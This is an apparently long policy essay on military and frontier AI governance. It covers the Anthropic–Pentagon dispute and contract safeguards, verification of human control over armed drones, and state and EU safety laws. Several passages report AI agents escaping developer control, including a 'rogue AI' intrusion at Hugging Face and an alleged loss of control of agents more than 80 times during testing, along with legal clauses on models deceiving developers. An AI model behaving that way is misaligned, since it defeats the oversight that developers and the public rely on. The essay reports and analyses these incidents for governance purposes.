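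Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in the second law to include training Claude to refuse. He was willing to assume Anthropic's intentions were noble, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought neighbouring words such as "sabotage" showed that Congress meant deliberate deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

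Henderson's reading seems better suited to AI. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, every developer that trains its models for safety meets part of the definition, and much depends on whom the Secretary distrusts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what could get them excluded.

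The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term. He calls the dispute essentially contractual in the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that the private talks had been respectful, and that nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing can't show which motive was the real one, because Anthropic made its final refusal and its public criticism in the same statement.

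Lin also had an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying that they were "very close here" on a new contract. An official who expected sabotage is unlikely to have written that. But the email fits a government using the designation to win a negotiation at least as well as it fits one punishing a critic, and in both cases Anthropic suffered for keeping its limits.

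On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample. The exclusion remains in force while the request is pending.

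### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the central clause, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Yet OpenAI also claims three red lines, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation.

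OpenAI can claim red lines while allowing all lawful purposes because it relies heavily on existing law and on its own technology. The pseudonymous blogger drew337494 objects in *Perfectly Transparent* that the weapons clause refers to Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. A weapon that passed the tests could therefore be lawful, but Anthropic's contract would still have forbidden Claude to operate it. A few days after the announcement, Altman said the two sides were adding clearer wording against domestic surveillance, which suggests that he also saw a weakness in the original text.

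Other suppliers seem to have asked for fewer limits. Axios reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other vendors had never shared Anthropic's concerns. The two best-documented sets of terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Applies, but Anthropic thinks it leaves gaps | The main basis for the limits |
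| Contract | Forbids two uses even when they are lawful | Allows all lawful purposes, with references to law and policy |
| Technical safeguards | Safety training, and a monitor that scores requests but cannot block them | Safety training, and classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Where the model runs | On systems belonging to the Pentagon or its contractors | In the cloud only, not on devices in the field |
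| What the supplier can see | Neither the requests nor the scores | Enough, OpenAI says, to verify its red lines independently |

Anthropic risked a great deal for a usage policy that it could not enforce through technology, and it could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The district court therefore calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor or a whistleblower. The contract still had some value, since it gave military lawyers a reason to say no and would have given Anthropic grounds to end the agreement if it discovered a breach.

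OpenAI's arrangement should let it see more, but a request may not contain enough information to show whether the use is allowed. A classifier could detect a request to match a list of names against phone records. It may not be able to determine whether the people are Americans or whether a judge has approved the search. OpenAI has also promised to involve its own staff, who could ask about this. If they found a breach, secrecy law would probably prevent them from telling the public. Keeping the model in the cloud rules out its use in weapons that must work without a connection, although a connected weapon could still receive its targets from a distant data centre.

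If the ability to restrict a model is a supply chain risk whatever the supplier's motive, then the government's security argument makes OpenAI a larger risk than Anthropic. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model, so it has more control over a live system than Anthropic ever had. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

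### Why the state is a special customer

Any large customer can threaten to buy elsewhere. When a state does so, the limit may fail to prevent the harm even though the company that set it never gives in. Suppose *n* suppliers could do the work and each has a probability *q* of keeping a limit. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is

*q*ⁿ.

If four suppliers each have an 80% chance of keeping their limits and decide independently, the chance that all four do is about 41%. They are unlikely to decide independently, though. If the state punishes the first to refuse, and this cuts the chance for each of the other three to 50%, the chance that all four keep their limits falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why punishing one company to deter the others can be worth more to a government than that company's product.

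A state can also classify the evidence that it broke a supplier's rules. Microsoft enforced its rule on surveillance against an Israeli intelligence unit only after journalists obtained leaked documents. That unit was using a commercial cloud, whereas anyone who leaked such documents from a classified American network would risk prison. A supplier that suspected a breach there would have little evidence to give a court or a newspaper, and if it wanted to keep the contract, it would have a strong reason not to ask.

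A clause requiring "lawful" use restricts the government less than it restricts a private customer, because the government can change or reinterpret some of the rules itself. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it, and government lawyers can adopt a broad reading of a surveillance statute without publishing it. Congress and the courts do constrain them, so the clause still imposes some limits. But a supplier that signs it accepts whatever the law permits later as well as what it permits today. Anthropic's limits would have changed only if Anthropic agreed.

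A state can punish a refusal far beyond the contract in question. Besides the designation, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's actions, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

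States also depend on suppliers, especially when one of them has the best model. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, and Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on it. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model around then. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that in May the government was still looking for ways to adopt Mythos while its lawyers defended the designation. A company with an ordinary product would have found it much harder to refuse.

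### Do limits on use erode faster than limits on development?

Five promises give no sign that limits on use fail sooner than promises about development, though five are too few to establish a rate. Among the limits on use, OpenAI dropped its ban on military use about 13 months after it launched ChatGPT, Google's pledge lasted more than six and a half years, and Anthropic's two limits have now lasted about two years. Among the promises about development, Anthropic's pause commitment lasted less than two and a half years, and after ten months OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to receive 20% of its computing power. The claim that limits on use fail sooner is still plausible, because a company can delete a line from its usage policy in an afternoon, without retraining a model or rebuilding its security.

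The date on which a company withdrew a limit also doesn't show what it had already conceded. Anthropic gave up some restrictions for national security customers, including those on offensive cyber operations, and then most of the rest during the negotiations, leaving only the two limits. Those concessions make its position look less firm. Anthropic never withdrew the two limits, but nobody outside the government can say whether the Pentagon always obeyed them.

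How much Anthropic sacrificed is also uncertain. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company had a reason to give the courts a high figure, and Lin's injunction suspended the broadest measures after less than a month. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and investors later bought its shares in a record offering. Still, Amodei refused after being told to expect the designation, and he accepted that risk when he could not have known that a judge would step in or that investors would stay.

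In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, arguing that rivals would carry on. It could have used the same argument to drop its limit on surveillance, since OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic probably treated the two promises differently because a long pause would have threatened its place at the frontier, whereas it could lose every military contract and still build the best model in the world. Failing to prevent something is also morally different from helping to do it, and a company can refuse to help regardless of what its rivals do.

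Whether a promise survives may depend more on how a customer applies pressure than on whether the promise concerns development or use. OpenAI and Google chose when to change their general policies, did so as military work was becoming more attractive, and could describe the change as an update. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic give up two specific limits by a fixed hour, with the press watching. Anthropic markets itself on safety, so giving in would have been an obvious retreat, and some of its staff and customers would have objected. Anthropic might have found it harder to refuse a less public offer with more money and no deadline.

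## Can governments check one another's promises about military AI?

Governments have no reliable way to check whether another state's forces keep humans in control of military AI. A supplier such as Anthropic at least has a contract with its military customer, while a rival state has only its own intelligence and whatever the other side chooses to show it. States have still promised to keep humans in control, and in September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

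### What states have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant result of official talks that had otherwise achieved little. The statement covers only the final decision. Either side could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a president might then have a few minutes to act on an AI-generated warning.

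The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states say they will test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the November 2023 revision left this out. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

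The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent. Foreign governments mostly can't check whether a review took place, though American officials can.

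Governments are still far from a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree to negotiate one, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for negotiations on a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, says the talks broke down early on 21 November. The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and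 JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute the weak result to American as well as Russian opposition.

That same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first statement is broader, since it covers every military decision that uses AI rather than only major actions. Being "involved" could also mean either approving a strike as it happens or signing a general plan a month earlier. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump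 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

### A drone with an approval switch

A small armed drone might carry a camera, a radio, a processor and software that recognises vehicles. When the software classifies an object as a tank, it sends the picture to an operator and waits. The drone attacks if the operator approves, and otherwise flies on. One setting controls whether the software waits for approval. If a technician changes it from "yes" to "no", the drone attacks as soon as the software recognises a target.

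Changing the setting doesn't alter the drone's airframe, camera or explosive, so a satellite photograph or a visit to the factory would show no change. An inspector who found the setting on "yes" on Monday couldn't know whether it was still on "yes" on Tuesday, because a technician could send the change to a thousand drones in minutes.

The state also has an ordinary military reason to build the switch. A drone that needs approval to attack has to give up if the enemy jams its radio, so commanders may want a mode that doesn't need approval, even if they intend never to use it. Finding that mode in the code would therefore not prove bad faith.

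An enemy who watches the drones in combat can learn a little more. If the drones keep attacking after losing their radio link, nobody is approving targets at that moment, but an operator may have chosen the targets before launch, as with cruise missiles. A drone that strikes a vehicle a tenth of a second after it comes into view probably did not wait for a person's approval. The enemy would still have trouble telling a deliberate policy from a malfunction.

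To do better, an inspector would need to see the software, which its owner has good reason to hide. Anyone who learned what the drone mistakes for a tank or how its radio works could build decoys or jam it more effectively. The inspector would also have to confirm that the drones in the field run the same software as the one inspected.

Even a drone with the switch in the right position may not be under much human control. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each finds a possible target every two minutes. The operator then gets a request every six seconds, which is hardly enough time to look at a picture, let alone question it. The state could still truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

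### Records, inspections and demonstrations

Arms-control researchers have proposed that weapons keep records of human decisions that their owners cannot secretly alter. For each attack, the system would store the picture the operator saw, the time, and a digital signature made with the operator's key. It would then calculate a short fingerprint of the new record combined with the previous fingerprint:

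*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint before it, and *H* is a function that gives a completely different result if anyone changes its input. The state would give the other side the latest fingerprint every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attacks, but if the state later changed or deleted a record, every fingerprint after it would no longer match the records. In a dispute, the state could disclose the records of one attack and keep the rest secret.

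These records would show tampering, but not omissions. A drone in its autonomous mode could attack without recording it. The other side could look for missing entries by comparing the records with the number of weapons used, much as it could use compute accounting to look for missing training runs. If a unit has used 500 drones but has records of only 480 approved attacks, it has 20 to explain. But in a war, some drones crash or are shot down before they attack, so the gap could easily be innocent. The signatures also wouldn't prove that a person approved each attack, because software with access to the operator's key could approve every request by itself.

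A tamper-resistant device could address some of this by releasing the weapon only after it received a valid signature. Rivals would have to trust the device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest how rivals might come to trust such a device for AI chips. Each of two rival blocs would supply its own security processor. Everything would pass through both, and the system would lock if their outputs disagreed, so neither bloc could cheat through a hidden flaw in its own processor.

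Aarne and Petrie designed their scheme for the most powerful AI chips, and they accept that people could still obtain small amounts of computing power outside it, which may be enough for a small drone. They also note that breaking rules on training requires compromising many chips, while breaking rules on use requires only a few. With their suggested factory check, if testers examine one finished device in a thousand, they have about a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only about a 5% chance of catching a batch of 50. Fifty drones could still do a great deal of damage.

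Inspecting only after a suspicious attack would expose fewer secrets than routine inspection. Investigators would ask for the records of that attack, question the operator and examine any wreckage. But they would need the suspected state's permission to enter, probably during a war, and the state could replace the software on its surviving drones before the investigators arrived. They also couldn't determine from the crater whether a person or software chose the target, since the explosive does the same damage either way.

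Governments could also demonstrate their systems to one another. Foreign officers might pick a drone at random from a warehouse and watch it find a target, then wait for an operator's approval before firing. This would prove that the state had built a working approval step, which is useful to know if that was in doubt. The officers would still not know whether the state's forces leave the step on in combat.

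### What the United States and China agreed on AI incidents

Even if states cannot prevent or detect every failure, they can try to keep one from starting a war. A malfunctioning drone swarm that crosses a border looks like an attack, and the government on the other side may have only minutes to decide how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

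In September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House described the result in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its two points on AI. The first is that the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The second is that they agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

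The Chinese text is almost the same but calls the technology AI. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A military AI accident might therefore fall under either channel or both.

Neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or named an office to respond. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, on the eve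 of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Whether a hotline works depends on these details. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

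A hotline can't verify what the caller says. A government whose drones had crossed a border would call to say it was an accident whether or not it had sent them on purpose. The recipient would have more reason to believe the caller if the drones turned back, or if the caller could send records that matched digital fingerprints the caller had already handed over.

### What arms control can and cannot teach

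Earlier treaties show what inspectors can do when a weapon has a physical form that they can count or measure.

| Agreement | What it bans or limits | What outsiders check | Closest equivalent in military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals intended as weapons | Stockpiles, their destruction, and chemical plants | The purpose of a program, with no stockpile to measure |
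| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins intended for hostile use | No inspections; members file reports on themselves | Public declarations of policy |
| Nuclear safeguards | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Quantities of uranium and plutonium | Chips in large data centres |
| New START (2011–2026) | Deployed American and Russian missiles, bombers and warheads | Numbers, through data exchanges, satellites and visits | Armed drones, whatever software they run |

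The Chemical Weapons Convention seems the most promising model, because it also has to separate permitted from forbidden uses of the same thing. Chlorine, for example, can be used to purify water or to kill soldiers. The convention therefore bans chemicals by purpose, and members may hold toxic ones only in types and quantities that fit a peaceful use. Inspectors can judge whether a warehouse holds far more than any factory needs. By July 2023, they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

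An approval switch has no equivalent quantity to count, because a state can make a thousand drones autonomous without producing a thousand of anything extra. Autonomous targeting also leaves no traces in soil or blood, as sarin does. After the 2017 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, investigators found sarin in samples and concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, although Syria had joined the convention and declared its stockpile.

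Inspectors have counted nuclear weapons without seeing their designs. Under New START, Russia and the United States could cover the warheads on a missile before the other side's inspectors arrived to count them. States could agree on a maximum number of armed drones and count them in a similar way. That would limit the damage that autonomous drones could do, but the drones within the limit could all have their switches off. Small drones are also much easier to build and hide than intercontinental missiles.

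Inspecting a drone's hardware can show whether anyone could approve its targets once it is in the air. Nobody can if it has no radio receiver or other link, so inspectors could partly check a ban on armed drones that lack such a link. But the presence of a receiver would not show that anyone uses it to approve targets. The methods for checking large training runs across borders would not help much either, because a developer can train a program to recognise tanks with a tiny fraction of the computing that a frontier model needs.

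Promises about military AI currently most resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members negotiated over inspections until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no verification body. The Soviet Union, one of its original sponsors, ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it until the early 1990s. A small group can work on either germs or software in an ordinary building and call the work defensive. The comparison is imperfect because most armies saw limited use for germs that might infect their own troops, whereas many of them badly want drones that jamming can't stop.

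### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

Supporters of such promises can argue that a state's own armed forces make a promise harder to break, even without foreign inspectors. Armed forces follow written rules, so if the rules require human approval, engineers build the approval step, instructors teach it, and planners allow time for it. Removing it later means issuing new orders to people trained to do the opposite, and some of them may object or disclose the change. An officer ordered to switch off the approval step can ask whether the policy has changed.

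A public promise also gives other states a standard to hold a government to. Few governments now openly defend biological weapons, even though nobody inspects for them, and the Soviet Union worked hard to hide its programme. A state that promised human control of its weapons and then boasted about fully autonomous ones would at least have to explain the contradiction.

The case against unverified promises is that other governments and the public may believe them. Legislators may feel less urgency about a treaty if they think their leaders have already solved the problem. A commander who expects a rival to wait for human approval may prepare for a slower attack than the rival launches.

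How much a signature should reassure anyone depends on who would refuse to sign. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival means to keep humans in control. If every sincere state would sign, and 90% of insincere ones would too, then the signature raises the chance only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 62.5%.

The percentages are invented, but a state gives up so little by signing that most insincere states probably would sign. A state that showed inspectors some of its secrets would give much stronger evidence that it was sincere, because a state that planned to cheat would be more reluctant to show them.

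The nuclear promise deserves more trust than the one about drones, although outsiders can check neither. Leaders have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so most would want to keep that promise anyway. With drones, governments are tempted to drop human approval every time the enemy jams a radio link, and more so if each side suspects that the other already has. A government can sensibly require human approval for its own forces without assuming in its defence planning that its enemies do the same.

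## What does law add to a voluntary promise?

Courts can fine companies, but not a state that breaks a promise to its rivals about drones. The law can require a company to make a promise, punish it for a false statement about one, or replace the promise with a duty that applies whatever the company has said.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety promises in a framework and follow it, but they choose most of what goes into it. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 bans deceptive business practices. A company can face a case under it for advertising safety tests it didn't run, but deceives nobody about tests if it never mentions them. The EU AI Act imposes fixed duties, and since February 2025 it has banned some uses of AI even if a provider's usage policy allows them.

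A ban is simpler to enforce than SB 53 or a rule against deception, as long as legislators chose the right thing to ban. The regulator only has to show that someone did the banned thing. Under SB 53, it has to compare a company's conduct with a framework that the company may have written vaguely, and in a deception case, it has to show that a claim was likely to mislead people.

### Development: California, New York and the EU code

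SB 53 places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish the framework, and a report with each new frontier model. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

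Under the bill, a company that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This allows the attorney general to enforce commitments that the company wrote voluntarily.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's financial regulator will have broad power to write further rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

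The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it releases that model in the EU.

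| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Size threshold | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in revenue for most duties | The same revenue threshold | 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it, with regular summaries to the state | Modelled on California's rules | Covers risks before release, but only for models bound for the EU market |
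| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Inspection | No power to inspect models | Regulator can write further rules | Commission can demand documents, test models and seek access to source code |

The penalties differ enormously. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. A company with that revenue earns $1 million, the amount of California's fine, every 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that could gain a day of sales by skipping a test would hardly notice California's fine, though it might still fear the publicity.

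California's threshold may also exclude many of the models it was meant to cover. Anthropic says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, most of them are probably not "frontier models" under SB 53, and the law would not require a report on them. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of them. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but legislators would have to adopt them.

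The case for starting with so light a law is that legislators know little about the risks and companies know more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while government bodies check their claims. So far California relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they say, and the report acknowledges that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models.

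### Protection for whistleblowers

California has no inspectors inside the companies, so it relies partly on their employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves.

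The law's weakness is that it protects only "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovers that a reward function has had access to a model's reasoning may not qualify. California's general employment law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but training against a model's reasoning may be dangerous without being illegal.

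### What California has enforced

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, although the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI believed the model could not do this, but as Gallagher points out, it also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. No independent party was responsible for interpreting the wording before the model was released.

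Google faced a similar complaint that month. In its framework, it promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". The updated Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google said the evaluations of the earlier model applied. It later said it had run further tests and found Deep Think safe to launch. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's own findings, suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released with its own model card a week later.

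The accusation from September is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises in this framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, remained the foundation of its approach. Anyone can check whether a system card gives a tier, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers or only assign them.

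California found that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion physically hurt nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but excludes deception during evaluations. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill.

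Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in Europe and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. He warns that a future incident might not be reportable if it is caused entirely by a model that a company never releases, since the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

### Can consumer law police safety claims?

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control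 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint also shows how hard it is to investigate without a power of inspection. The attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

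The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is testing similar law at the national level. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

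Consumer law suits some safety claims better than others. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A false claim that nobody reads customers' chats would probably meet that test. It is harder to show that people chose a chatbot because its developer monitored reinforcement learning runs. Consumer law also fits the July intrusion less well, because the main victim was another company. California's nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because a nuisance can harm people who never bought anything.

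The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order that sets requirements for the company, then seek fines if the company breaks them. Such an order could be valuable because it can require regular outside assessments for years. But the order comes after the harm, and the agency has little basis for a case against a company that makes only vague claims about caring for safety.

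### Use: what the EU bans and what it leaves out

The EU AI Act goes much further than American law in limiting how AI is used. Among other practices, it bans scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, and scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

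For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system. An employer has to follow the provider's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, tell workers about the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These logs would give an inspector evidence about customers that outsiders normally lack.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU's Council and Parliament both supported those dates in early 2026, and the delay did not cover the bans.

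The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. An army could use an autonomous weapon, or an intelligence agency could analyse intercepted calls, without breaking the Act. If police borrowed the agency's system for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use. The exemption covers the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over, so in those areas a supplier's contract could still restrict a European government more than the Act does.

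### How legal promises shrink

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a promise earns a company $300,000 worth of public trust, but there is a 20% chance that the company will break it by accident and pay the maximum fine. If the maximum is $1 million, the expected fine is $200,000 and the promise is worth making, but if the maximum is $3 million, the expected fine is $600,000 and the company does better not to make it. The figures for trust and accidents are invented, but higher fines can weaken real frameworks in the same way if the law doesn't also specify what a framework must contain.

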